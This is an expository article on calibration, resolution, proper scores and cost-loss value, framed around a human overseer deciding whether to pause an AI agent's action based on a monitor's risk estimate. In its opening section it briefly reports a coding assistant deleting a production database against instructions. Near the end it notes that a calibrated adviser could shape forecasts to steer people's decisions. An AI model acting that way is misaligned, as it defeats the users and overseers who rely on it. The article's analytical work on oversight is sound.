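# Which notion of calibration a human overseer acting on AI advice needs

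## What calibration means and what an overseer has to decide

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about thirty of them, the forecaster is calibrated at 30%. Meteorologists usually call this property reliability. Machine learning researchers use calibration to judge models that attach a probability or confidence level to their answers.

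Most people who receive a probability have a decision to make. Suppose an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) is about to run a command on a company's database, and a monitoring system, the adviser, estimates a 4% chance of damage. An employee, the overseer, can let the command run or hold it until someone has checked it. The overseer needs the adviser because the risk is hard to work out alone. The question is which property of the adviser's estimate protects the overseer from bad decisions, and whether the usual measures of calibration detect that property.

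People who evaluate AI agents already report calibration measures with decisions in mind. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, which scored, among other things, how well each agent's confidence matched its actual success. The researchers wanted to help users "act, verify, or defer", and were concerned with cases like that of Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Their three metrics for confidence are the expected calibration error, a measure of how well confidence separates successes from failures, and the Brier score. None of the three formulas accounts for how harmful a mistake is, and the researchers measure the severity of harm separately, under safety.

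### When to act

The standard model of the overseer's choice comes from weather research, where versions of it date from the 1920s. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, describes someone deciding whether to protect against an event such as ice on the road. Protective action costs C whether or not the ice comes. Without protection, ice causes a loss L and a mild night costs nothing.

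| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Act | C | C |
| Do not act | L | 0 |

When the event has probability q, acting costs C every time, and not acting costs L a fraction q of the time, or qL on average. Acting has the lower average cost when C is less than qL, which means q is greater than C/L. This cost-loss ratio is the overseer's threshold, and it is all the overseer needs to know about the stakes. If a check costs 1 and an unchecked harmful action costs 20, the overseer should check whenever the probability of harm is above 5%.

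A threshold that low is quite ordinary. Richardson collects ratios from earlier studies of real decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. In each case, people should take precautions even when the harm is unlikely.

The threshold changes slightly if the losses are defined differently. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory, uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is q. Carrying it on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, getting wet without it has a loss of 0.9, and the other two outcomes have no loss. The expected loss is 0.1(1 − q) with the umbrella and 0.9q without it, so the two are equal at q = 0.1. In this version, the threshold is the loss from a needless precaution divided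 by that loss plus the loss from omitting a needed one. For the overseer, a check that catches real harm would have no loss, and the threshold would be 1/21 instead of 1/20. The choice of version hardly matters as long as it is used consistently.

The model simplifies by assuming that acting prevents the whole loss, that cost and loss can be measured on one scale, and that the overseer cares only about the long-run average. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, questions the last assumption. His example has thirty forecasts, an event that occurs once in thirty cases, and a precaution costing a tenth of the loss. With the warning system he simulates, the average total loss is lowest when 8% of the harmless cases set off a false alarm, but the risk of a very bad month is lowest when 23% do. An overseer who worries more about a ruinous run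 of misses than about steady small costs should therefore act at lower probabilities than C/L.

The same table gives two reference points. Without advice, the overseer knows only the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, and can do no better than always act or never act, whichever is cheaper. With perfect foresight, the overseer would pay C when the event was coming and nothing otherwise. Advice is valuable to the extent that it lowers the expense (the average cost plus loss per case) from the first level towards the second. Forecasters use a measure called relative economic value, which is the fraction of this gap that the advice closes.

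### Calibration, resolution and scores

An adviser is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p it uses, the event happens in a share p of the cases to which it gives that probability. This condition applies to groups of cases and doesn't determine the right probability for any single case. Gopalan and Hu point out that two forecasters can both be calibrated even if one gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and the other gives 30%, because each has put tomorrow in a different group of days.

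Real advisers miss the condition by some amount, most commonly measured by the expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is the average absolute gap between each stated probability p and the observed frequency f, weighted by the fraction w of the time the adviser states p, so it equals the sum of w·|p − f|. An adviser who states many different probabilities rarely repeats one often enough to yield a frequency, so evaluators group the probabilities into bins, and the resulting ECE depends on the choice of bins. For this reason, Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, calls binned ECE a biased and inconsistent estimator.

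The larger problem is that an adviser can have an ECE of zero without distinguishing riskier cases from safer ones. If harm occurs in 4% of cases overall, an adviser who says 4% every time is perfectly calibrated. Gopalan and Hu and Simeone both use this example to separate calibration from usefulness. This adviser lacks resolution, which is how far the observed frequencies of harm, grouped by the adviser's stated probability, differ from the base rate. An adviser with high resolution sorts cases into groups with different rates of harm, even if the probabilities it states for those groups are wrong.

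The Brier score covers both. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. In 1973 Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification, showed how to split it. In a group with stated probability p and observed frequency f, the average squared difference comes to (p − f)² + f(1 − f). Average this over all groups, write b for the base rate, and the score becomes

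Brier score = average of (p − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b).

The term (p − f)² is the squared calibration error. The term (f − b)² is resolution, which is subtracted because it improves the score. The remaining term, b(1 − b), depends only on how common the event is, so no adviser can change it. An adviser who always gives the base rate scores b(1 − b), because the other two terms are zero.

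The Brier score is also a proper score, which means that an adviser does best on average by stating what it believes. If an adviser believes the risk is 16%, stating 16% gives an expected Brier score of 0.134, which is better than the 0.160 it would get by stating 0%. If the score used the absolute difference instead of the squared one, stating 16% would give an expected penalty of 0.269 and stating 0% only 0.160, so the adviser would do better by stating 0%. Brocker and Smith (2007), in *Scoring probabilistic forecasts*, argue that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts in an internally consistent way. ECE is not a proper score, and an adviser judged on ECE alone can get a perfect score by repeating the base rate and withholding everything else it knows.

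ECE can also change sharply when an adviser's probabilities barely change. Gopalan and Hu imagine two equally common kinds of case, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does. An adviser who gives 50% to both has an ECE of zero. If the adviser instead gives 49.9% to the first kind and 50.1% to the second, ECE rises to 0.499. Yet the adviser now distinguishes the two kinds perfectly, and an overseer with a threshold of 50% would make no more mistakes. The change makes no difference to an overseer with a threshold of 5%, because all of these probabilities are far above it.

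### Three ways for a forecast to be good

In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished three things people mean when they call a forecast good. Consistency is the match between what the forecaster states and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between forecasts and what then happens. Value is the benefit decision makers get from using the forecasts.

Proper scores are meant to encourage consistency, but outsiders cannot observe it directly. When Brooks and Doswell (1996) compared a set of weather forecasts with the observations, they said at the outset that they could not comment on consistency. ECE, resolution and the Brier score all measure quality, and can be computed from a list of stated probabilities and outcomes. Measuring value also requires knowing the decision-maker's costs and losses.

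A forecast can improve on a single measure of quality and become less useful. Murphy reported that the relationship between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value may not even rise consistently with quality unless one treats quality as having several aspects.

### Four advisers and one overseer

An invented example shows how widely the quality and value of forecasts can differ. Pausing an action gives the overseer a loss of 1 and an unchecked harmful action gives a loss of 20, so the threshold for pausing is a 5% risk of harm. The true risk is 1% in 80% of cases and 16% in the other 20%, which makes it 4% overall. Four advisers estimate the risk, and the overseer takes each one's estimates at face value.

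| Adviser | Gives to low-risk cases (true risk 1%) | Gives to high-risk cases (true risk 16%) | Overseer pauses | ECE | Brier score | Expense per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 4% | nothing | 0 | 0.0384 | 0.80 |
| B | 1% | 16% | high-risk cases | 0 | 0.0348 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.4% | 4% | nothing | 0.029 | 0.0377 | 0.80 |
| D | 4% | 60% | high-risk cases | 0.112 | 0.0742 | 0.36 |
| No advice | – | – | nothing | – | – | 0.80 |
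| Perfect foresight | – | – | harmful cases only | – | – | 0.04 |

An overseer who never pauses loses 20 in 4% of cases, or 0.80 on average. An overseer who pauses exactly the high-risk cases loses 0.36 on average. Of this, 0.20 comes from losing 1 for each pause in 20% of cases, and 0.16 comes from losing 20 in 1% of the remaining 80%.

Adviser A is perfectly calibrated, but it knows nothing and its advice is worthless. Adviser B is just as well calibrated and cuts the overseer's expense by more than half. A and B have the same ECE but different Brier scores. Adviser C has a small calibration error, which loses the overseer everything that B's advice would have saved. Adviser D serves this overseer exactly as well as B, but ranks last on both measures, with an ECE almost four times C's and a Brier score nearly twice A's.

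The 5% threshold explains this. C understates every risk, and it gives the high-risk cases 4% instead of 16%, which puts them below the threshold. D overstates every risk by much more, but it still puts the safe cases below the threshold, at 4%, and the high-risk cases above it, at 60%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a paper on medical classifiers, makes the general point that when a score is calibrated only at the threshold, knowing whether any other value is above or below it is enough to decide.

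If an adviser is calibrated, taking its probabilities at face value is the best way to use them, whatever the stakes. Among all the cases given the same probability, that probability is the true frequency of harm, so the cost-loss rule picks the action with the lower expected loss for each such group. Ignoring the probabilities and going by the base rate is another way to use them, so an overseer who trusts calibrated advice never does worse on average than one who has no advice. Gopalan and Hu prove this for every decision problem. They also prove the converse, that if taking an adviser's probabilities at face value is the best use of them in every decision problem, the adviser must be perfectly calibrated. D doesn't contradict the theorem, because D faces only one decision problem here.

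Simeone gives a similar proof and points out its limit. The overseer's decision is optimal only among those based on the adviser's number alone, and only on average over the cases that share that number. Adviser A gives every case the same number, so the average is over all cases, and the loss is still 0.80 even though the guarantee holds.

A calibrated adviser also lets the overseer plan for losses. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls this property "no surprises", meaning that the loss decision makers expect from the stated probabilities equals the loss they incur. Adviser B's probabilities imply a loss of 0.36, which matches the overseer's actual loss. An overseer who believes C expects a loss of 0.22 but incurs 0.80. With D, the overseer expects a loss of 0.84 and incurs only 0.36, but might well have rejected the arrangement if they had to justify it in advance.

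The expense column does not show that A and C fail in different ways. C sorts the cases exactly as B does, and only its labels are wrong. Anyone with a record of past outcomes can turn C into B by relabelling its 4% as 16% and its 0.4% as 1%. Richardson recommends this kind of correction for weather forecasts whose probabilities are off. The overseer could also keep C's labels and pause at anything above 2%. Relabelling cannot help A, because A gives every case the same number. In Murphy's split, B, C and D all have a resolution of 0.0036, and A has none.

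Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, give an example in which an informative but miscalibrated forecaster is at least as good as a perfectly calibrated one in every decision problem. Rain falls on half of all days. The calibrated forecaster always gives 50%. The other gives 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is right every time. On the remaining days it is slightly miscalibrated, giving 49% when the true frequency is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%.

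D has no such standing. Its success depends on where this overseer's threshold happens to be, and a different loss from an unchecked harmful action is enough to undo it. Keep the cost of pausing at 1:

| Loss from an unchecked harmful action | Threshold | No advice | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
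| 40 | 2.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

When the loss doubles to 40, the ranking of C and D reverses. C's 4% is now above the threshold and its 0.4% is below, so C does as well as B. D's numbers are both above the threshold, so the overseer pauses everything. When the loss is only 4, pausing isn't worthwhile even in the high-risk cases, but D's 60% leads the overseer to pause them anyway, which gives a higher average loss than having no adviser. C can also do harm, but only at larger stakes. With a loss of 125, the threshold is 0.8%, and an overseer who trusts C lets the low-risk cases through. The average loss is then 1.20, compared with 1 for pausing everything. Only A and B never leave an overseer worse off than having no advice. An adviser who doesn't know the stakes has reason to worry about the worst case across all of them, and calibration decision loss is a measure of that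 worst case.

This dependence on the threshold also explains D's very poor Brier score. Richardson notes that the Brier skill score, which compares an adviser's Brier score with that of the base rate, equals the overall value of the forecasts to a population of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In that population, D's 60% misleads the 44 users in every hundred whose thresholds lie between 16% and 60%. C's 4% misleads only the 12 in every hundred with thresholds between 4% and 16%, but they include this overseer, whose threshold is 5%.

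## European rain forecasts and the users they helped

Meteorologists were measuring what forecasts are worth to their users long before AI systems supplied probabilities. Anders Ångström, a Swedish meteorologist, published a version of the cost-loss model in 1922. Thompson applied the model in 1952 in a paper on the shortcomings of categorical forecasts, which state only that an event will or won't happen. In 1977 Murphy used it to compare base-rate, categorical and probability forecasts. He showed that fully reliable probabilities are worth at least as much as the other two to users with any cost-loss ratio.

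The comparison with the base rate holds for any calibrated advice, because a user who compares each probability with C/L takes the cheaper action in every group of cases. The same reasoning covers a yes/no version of the forecasts, whose user protects only when the chance of rain is above 50%, whatever C/L is. If C/L is 0.1 and the chance of rain is 30%, this user is told "no rain" and loses 0.3L on average, when protection would have cost 0.1L.

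The argument covers only yes/no forecasts made from the same probabilities. A yes/no forecast from a better-informed source can be worth more than a reliable but vague probability.

Murphy's result ranks the three kinds of forecast but doesn't measure how much each is worth. Richardson measured that in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (1998), a technical memorandum of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that became a journal article in 2000.

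### Why value peaks at the base rate

To derive a formula for relative economic value, express every expense as a fraction of L, so that protection costs α = C/L. Let b be the base rate. Let H be the hit rate, the share of events for which the user protects, and F the false alarm rate, the share of non-events for which the user protects. The average expense is then

- min(α, b) for a user who knows only the base rate,
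- αb with perfect foresight,
- αHb + αF(1 − b) + (1 − H)b with the forecast.

The value V is the first expense minus the third, divided by the first minus the second. The result is easier to read with one abbreviation, k = α(1 − b) / b(1 − α), which compares the odds at the user's threshold with the odds of the event. It is below 1 when α is below b, and above 1 when α is above b. Then

V = 1 − F − (1 − H)/k, when α is at most b,

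V = H − kF, when α is at least b.

Without a forecast, a user in the first group would protect every day. The forecast lets this user skip protection on a share 1 − F of the harmless days, but it occasionally misses an event. A user in the second group would never protect without a forecast, so the forecast helps by catching a share H of the events, though it also causes false alarms. As α rises towards b, the penalty for misses shrinks and V rises. Once α passes b, the penalty for false alarms grows and V falls. V therefore peaks at C/L = b, where it equals H − F. Each probability threshold gives a curve that peaks at b, so if users each choose the threshold that is best for them, the resulting curve peaks there too.

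The base rate is least helpful to users at the peak, because always protecting and never protecting cost them the same. In a recent example, *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) uses AI weather models to decide when electricity companies should send out repair crews ahead of storms. The forecasts are most valuable at a cost-loss ratio of 0.022, close to the base rate, where their value is 0.377 one day ahead and 0.302 five days ahead.

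The two formulas also imply that V is positive only if the user's threshold lies between how often the event happens after a "no" and how often it happens after a "yes". A user whose threshold is outside that range should do the same thing whichever forecast comes, and so gains nothing from it.

### Light rain and heavy rain

Richardson applied the measure to the European Centre's forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. He tested how well they predicted, five days ahead, whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in 24 hours. He started with the control forecast, a single run of the weather model that gives a plain yes or no. It gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect foresight, but it gave no value to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6.

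These limits imply that it rained after roughly 20% of the dry forecasts and 60% of the wet ones. An orchard owner with a ratio of 0.05 can't use such a forecast, because even after a dry one the chance of rain is about four times the owner's threshold. An AI monitor that only flags actions or lets them pass has the same limitation. An overseer with a 5% threshold can rely on it only if fewer than 5% of the unflagged actions are harmful.

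The European Centre also runs an ensemble, a set of model runs from slightly different starting conditions. The share of runs with rain serves as the probability of rain. Richardson plotted the value of acting at stated probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, and different users did best with different cutoffs. When each user had the best cutoff, the ensemble was worth more than the control forecast to everyone and helped a much wider range of users.

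Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, found the same pattern over Europe in the summer of 2014, in forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain made four and six days ahead. The single forecast came from the Centre's high-resolution model, but it still had less value than the ensemble at every cost-loss ratio, and no value at high and low ratios.

Heavy rain is a harder test, and more like the overseer's problem, because it is rare. Rain above 20 mm had a base rate of 0.02. The ensemble's value reached about 0.6 for users with ratios near 0.02 and was small for most others. Richardson computed two common summary scores for these forecasts. The Brier skill score was 0.06, which suggests that the forecasts were almost useless, while the ROC skill score was 0.65. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the cutoff for acting falls. The ROC skill score rescales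 the area under that curve so that 0 means no ability to tell wet days from dry ones and 1 means perfect ability.

The same conflict appeared in the Centre's forecasts of large upper-air anomalies in the spring of 2002. Their ROC skill stayed above 40% for all ten days, but they had no Brier skill after day 8.

### The users behind the Brier score

The link between the Brier score and users spread evenly over cost-loss ratios from 0 to 1 goes back to a result that Murphy published in 1966. Suppose that these users all have the same potential loss, 1, and that they all take the stated probability p at face value. Users with α below p protect and pay α. Users with α above p don't, and lose 1 if the event happens. Write y = 1 if it happens and y = 0 if it doesn't. Averaged over the users, the expense is

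p²/2 + y(1 − p) = (p − y)²/2 + y/2.

When this is also averaged over many forecasts, it equals half the Brier score plus half the base rate. With perfect foresight, the same users would pay half the base rate. The Brier score is therefore twice their average expense in excess of that amount. The Brier skill score is the saving the whole population makes, as a fraction of what it could have saved with perfect foresight.

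Palmer and Richardson describe the Brier skill score more loosely, as the average of the value curve over all cost-loss ratios. The score equals the users' total savings divided by the total they would save with perfect forecasts. Averaging each user's percentage gives a different number, because users whose cost-loss ratios are near the base rate have more to save and so count for more in the totals. For adviser B in the earlier example, the plain average of the value curve is 0.05 and the Brier skill score is 0.09.

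They also extend the result to the continuous ranked probability skill score, one of the Centre's headline scores, which averages over rainfall amounts as well as users. They write that if perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, forecasts with a score of 0.2 would save €20 billion. That follows only if real users' cost-loss ratios are distributed as the score assumes.

Users' cost-loss ratios probably aren't spread evenly. The ratios that Richardson collected for raisin drying, orchards, aircraft fuel and road gritting run from 0.01 to 0.125, and he adds that general economic considerations also make low ratios more likely than high ones. An even spread would put seven-eighths of users above the highest ratio on his list. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, the paper on Google DeepMind's AI weather model of that name, also object that the Brier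 score puts much of its weight on thresholds that are irrelevant in practice, especially for extreme events, where people often prepare on a small probability.

The even spread explains the Brier ranking of the four advisers. In the high-risk cases, D's 60% misleads more than three times as many of these users as C's 4%. The average loss for each misled user is also larger, 0.22 per case against 0.06, so the total loss is about 13 times C's. The Brier score squares the gap between stated and true risk because a wider gap both misleads more users and increases their average loss.

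Nearly all the users harmed by D have thresholds above 16%. The next table compares the evenly spread population with one whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 12.5%, the ratio for road gritting. Each entry is the saving as a fraction of the possible saving.

| Adviser | Thresholds from 0 to 100% (Brier skill score) | Thresholds from 0 to 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.43 |
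| C | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| D | −0.93 | 0.34 |

D moves from last place to second. Its 60% misleads nobody in the second population, because everyone there should act at 16% anyway. Both populations are invented, but the second is closer to the measured ratios.

The choice of user population can also affect how people build a forecasting system. Richardson studied an idealised ensemble with perfectly reliable probabilities and found that increasing its size beyond 30 to 50 runs did little to improve the Brier skill score. For an event with a base rate of 0.01 and users concentrated at low ratios, he found potential benefits from several hundred runs. An ensemble of 50 runs can't produce a probability between 0 and 2%, and some of these users need to know whether the risk is above or below 1%.

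### One threshold at a time

An evaluator who knows the overseer's threshold doesn't need to average over anyone else's. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2016, use a score with a single threshold θ, which stands for the cost-loss ratio. It has three possible values:

- θ, if the stated probability is above θ and the event doesn't happen,
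- 1 − θ, if the stated probability is at or below θ and the event happens,
- 0 otherwise.

These are the user's regrets relative to perfect foresight, in units of L. A needless precaution wastes C, and a missed event costs L minus the C the user would have spent preventing it. For the overseer with a 5% threshold, the average score is 0.016 with adviser B or D and 0.038 with A or C, so the advisers rank in the same order as they do on expense.

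Under some technical conditions, every proper score for a yes/no event is a weighted sum of single-threshold scores, a result that Ehm and colleagues trace to work published in 1966 and 1989. Choosing a proper score therefore means choosing how much weight to give each threshold. Equal weights produce the Brier score. The logarithmic score has weights proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a threshold of 5% counts about five times as much as one of 50%.

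The logarithmic score still ranks D last of the four advisers, because it gives considerable weight to thresholds between 16% and 60%, so it may suit a cautious overseer less well than it seems to. It also gives an infinite penalty to an adviser who states 0% for something that then happens. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who found the value judgement behind this penalty unacceptable.

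Plain accuracy belongs to the same family. If anything above 50% counts as a "yes", the share of cases an adviser gets wrong is twice the single-threshold score at θ = 50%. This measure applies to users who mind a false alarm as much as a miss.

No set of weights suits everybody, so Ehm and colleagues propose plotting the average score at every threshold in a graph they call a Murphy diagram. If one adviser's curve is lower than another's at every threshold, that adviser is at least as good under every proper score and for every cost-loss ratio. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) points out that if the curves cross, one can construct two proper scores that rank the advisers in opposite orders.

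Dimitriadis and colleagues found such a crossing in forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017. Flares of the size in question occurred on about 30% of days. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were well calibrated but poor at telling flare days from quiet ones. Trinity College Dublin's forecasts were better at telling them apart but much worse calibrated. The Korean forecasts had the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193. Yet the Dublin forecasts were better for users with thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean forecasts were better only above 50%. Someone who could protect expensive equipment at little cost would therefore have chosen the wrong forecasts by relying on either calibration or the Brier score.

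### Potential value and value at face value

Richardson's curves for the ensemble assume that each user acts at whichever stated probability works best for that user. This is the user's own cost-loss ratio when the forecasts are reliable, but it can be some other number when they aren't, and the user would have to discover it. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2018) describes the alternative, in which a user takes the probability at face value and compares it directly with their cost-loss ratio, whether or not the forecast is reliable.

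The two assumptions give two different quantities. Potential value is what a user could get from a forecast after finding the best cutoff. Value at face value is what a user gets by believing the number. They coincide for a calibrated adviser, and for any other adviser the difference between them is what miscalibration costs that user. The four advisers show how large it can be:

| Cost-loss ratio | Potential value of B, C and D | B at face value | C at face value | D at face value |
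|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |

B, C and D have the same potential value at every cost-loss ratio, because they differ only in the labels they give to the same two groups. But an overseer with a 5% threshold who believed what they stated would get more than half the value of perfect foresight from B and D, and nothing from C. Potential value also can't fall below zero, since the best cutoff may be one at which the user always acts or never acts, so D's −0.60 would appear as 0.

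Dimitriadis and colleagues recalibrate each set of flare forecasts by replacing the stated probabilities with observed frequencies, without reversing their order, and then score the set again. The improvement shows how much miscalibration worsened the score, whichever proper score they use. With a single-threshold score, it is the gap between potential value and face value for one kind of user. At a threshold of 50%, users who believed the Dublin forecasts would have been wrong on 27.5% of days, and users who believed the Korean forecasts on 27.3%. After recalibration, the figures are about 23% and 27%. The Dublin forecasts contained considerably more information, but miscalibration eliminated that advantage.

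The distinction also complicates Richardson's explanation of the difference between the two skill scores for heavy rain, 0.06 and 0.65. He attributes it to the users that each score represents, but some of it could come from miscalibration. Miscalibration lowers the Brier skill score, which is computed from the stated probabilities, but not the ROC skill score, which depends only on how the forecasts rank the days.

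Which quantity matters to an overseer depends on whether the overseer has a record of the adviser's past forecasts and their outcomes. With years of records, the overseer can find the best cutoff and get most of the potential value. An overseer with a new adviser and few recorded harms has to rely on the stated number. Even with a long record, an evaluator who picks the best cutoff on the same data used to measure the result tends to overestimate potential value somewhat, because some of the apparent gain will be luck.

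### What AI weather papers report

Recent papers on AI weather models use both versions, often under the same name. In their GenCast paper (*Nature*, 2025), Price and colleagues report potential value, the highest value across all possible cutoffs, and call it relative economic value for short. They explain that ensembles are rarely perfectly calibrated and that they want to know what a system could offer after recalibration. On this measure, for users with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 who are deciding whether to prepare for a tropical cyclone, GenCast's value is 11% higher than that of the European Centre's ensemble one day ahead and 106% higher five days ahead. These figures compare the information in the two systems, but they don't establish how a user would fare by preparing whenever GenCast's stated probability exceeded 1%.

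Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *MW-Nowcast*, also take the maximum over cutoffs. Their Microsoft model predicts heavy rain up to six hours ahead. In the United States, it kept positive value over a broad range of cost-loss ratios at four and six hours, when the value of rival methods was close to zero. It uses four ensemble members, so its probabilities can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The researchers chose their test cases for strong rain and severe storms. Value depends on the base rate, so the curves may look different in routine use, where quiet hours are much more common.

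*Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) is unusually clear that its figures are the maximum potential value among the cutoffs tested, not the value realised with a cutoff fixed in advance. The names do little to distinguish these versions of value. Palmer and Richardson, for example, use the phrase "potential economic value" while describing a user who takes the stated probability at face value and acts when it exceeds C/L.

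In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) added random variation to Aardvark Weather, an AI model that produces a single forecast directly from raw observations, to turn it into an ensemble of 49 forecasts. They tested it on unusually high and low values of six weather variables, each with a base rate of about 10%. Ten days ahead, the ensemble's maximum value was 0.32, compared with 0.07 for the original single forecast. The researchers did not adjust the probabilities afterwards, so a user could have had this value by acting on them as stated. However, the maximum is taken over cost-loss ratios, so it applies to the users who gain most, and someone with a ratio of 0.01 should expect much less.

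*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) follows the GenCast calculation but uses each cost-loss ratio as the cutoff, so it measures the value to users who take the forecast probabilities at face value. For rain, wind speed and upper-air pressure patterns, its models provided little or no value to users with ratios below 0.01. The models may be unable to pick out the riskier days when probabilities are that low, or they may pick them out but state probabilities that are slightly wrong near zero. Calculating potential value for the same forecasts would distinguish between these explanations, and recalibration can fix only the second problem.

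## Frost and heat decisions made with two weather models

A user who takes probabilities at face value needs them to be accurate only where they affect the decision. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) builds on this idea to define decision calibration. A predictor is decision calibrated for a set of decision makers if each of them can use the stated probabilities to correctly calculate their average loss from following their own decision rule or that of anyone else in the set.

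Decision calibration was meant for problems with many possible outcomes. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples is a model that gives probabilities for seven skin conditions. Full calibration would require that, among all patients given the same list of seven probabilities, the conditions occur in those proportions. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so checking this takes too much data. A hospital that only chooses between treating and not treating needs much less data. Zhao and colleagues prove that a manageable number of cases is enough to test for decision calibration, or to achieve it by adjusting the model, as long as the decision makers choose among a limited number of actions.

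In a test on images of skin lesions, the hospital's actual loss before recalibration was generally much greater than the loss the probabilities implied. After recalibration, the actual and implied losses almost matched. In a wider test with 500 randomly generated loss functions, recalibration also narrowed the gap between predicted and actual loss, but it reduced the actual loss only slightly.

For a yes/no event such as harm from an AI agent's command, Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, prove that an adviser that uses a finite number of different probabilities is decision calibrated for every threshold if and only if it is calibrated in the ordinary sense. Decision calibration is a weaker requirement only when it covers fewer decision makers, such as a single overseer with a known threshold.

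### What decision calibration guarantees

A decision-calibrated adviser gives a set of decision makers two guarantees. Each knows their average loss in advance, and none would do better by using another member's decision rule. If the set contains only one overseer, the second guarantee is empty because there is no other rule to compare. The first can hold even when the forecasts are uninformative. Derr and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who always says 50% to someone whose loss is the squared error. That loss is 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so the forecaster predicts the loss perfectly without knowing anything about the event.

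A stricter condition avoids this. Among the actions the overseer pauses, the average stated probability of harm should equal the actual frequency of harm, and likewise among the actions the overseer lets through. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) found that if this is all a decision maker knows about an adviser, taking the probabilities at face value gives the best worst-case result. The two averages determine the average loss of an overseer who does this, whatever the true risks of individual cases are. Any other rule might do better or worse, but it can't do better if every stated probability is exactly right, which the condition allows.

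An overseer with more information can still improve on this. Suppose an overseer with a 5% threshold pauses two equally large groups of actions. The first has a stated risk of 6% and a true risk of 1%, and the second has a stated risk of 26% and a true risk of 31%. Stated and true risk both average 16%, so the condition holds, but pausing the first group is a mistake. If an unchecked harmful action causes a loss of 20, letting that group through has an expected loss of 0.20 per case, compared with 1 for pausing it. An overseer could find the mistake in past records, but someone who knew only the averages couldn't tell whether the 6% was too high or too low.

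An adviser who always states the base rate is decision-calibrated, just as it is calibrated in the ordinary sense. The guarantees of decision calibration cover only decisions based on the forecast alone, and they hold only on average, so a hospital can't promise them to an individual patient, as Zhao and colleagues warn. A decision-calibrated adviser can also have its own goals. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) describes how such an adviser can choose among decision-calibrated forecasts to influence people's actions.

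An overseer therefore needs to watch both the expense itself and the gap between the expected and actual expense. Among the four advisers in the earlier example, A and B both have a gap of zero but very different expenses, while B and D have the same expense but very different gaps.

### Frost, heat and wind

Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, measured both quantities for two weather models. The models were IFS ENS, the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, and ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learned model that generates many possible forecasts from the last two states of the atmosphere. Each produced 50 forecasts at a time for 2021, up to 15 days ahead. They then simulated people who always took the action with the lowest expected cost according to the model's forecasts.

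In the frost task, a farmer in Europe decides whether to protect a crop. The plants die at or below a temperature θ and are safe at θ + 3 °C or above. A number r between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two possible mistakes:

| | At or below θ | At or above θ + 3 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | 0 | 10(1 − r) |
| Do not protect | 10r | 0 |

Between the two temperatures, the costs change linearly with temperature. The farmer can therefore reduce the forecast to one number, the average severity, which counts a killing frost as 1, a safe night as 0 and anything in between as a fraction. Protection has the lower expected cost when this average is above 1 − r.

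With θ = 0 °C and r = 0.7, a missed frost costs 7 and needless protection costs 3. Suppose 40 of the 50 forecasts are for a safe night, five are for 1.5 °C and five are for a killing frost. The average severity is 0.15, below the threshold of 0.3, so the farmer leaves the crop unprotected. The expected cost is 7 × 0.15 = 1.05, compared with 2.55 for protecting it. If the temperature then falls to −1 °C, the farmer loses 7.

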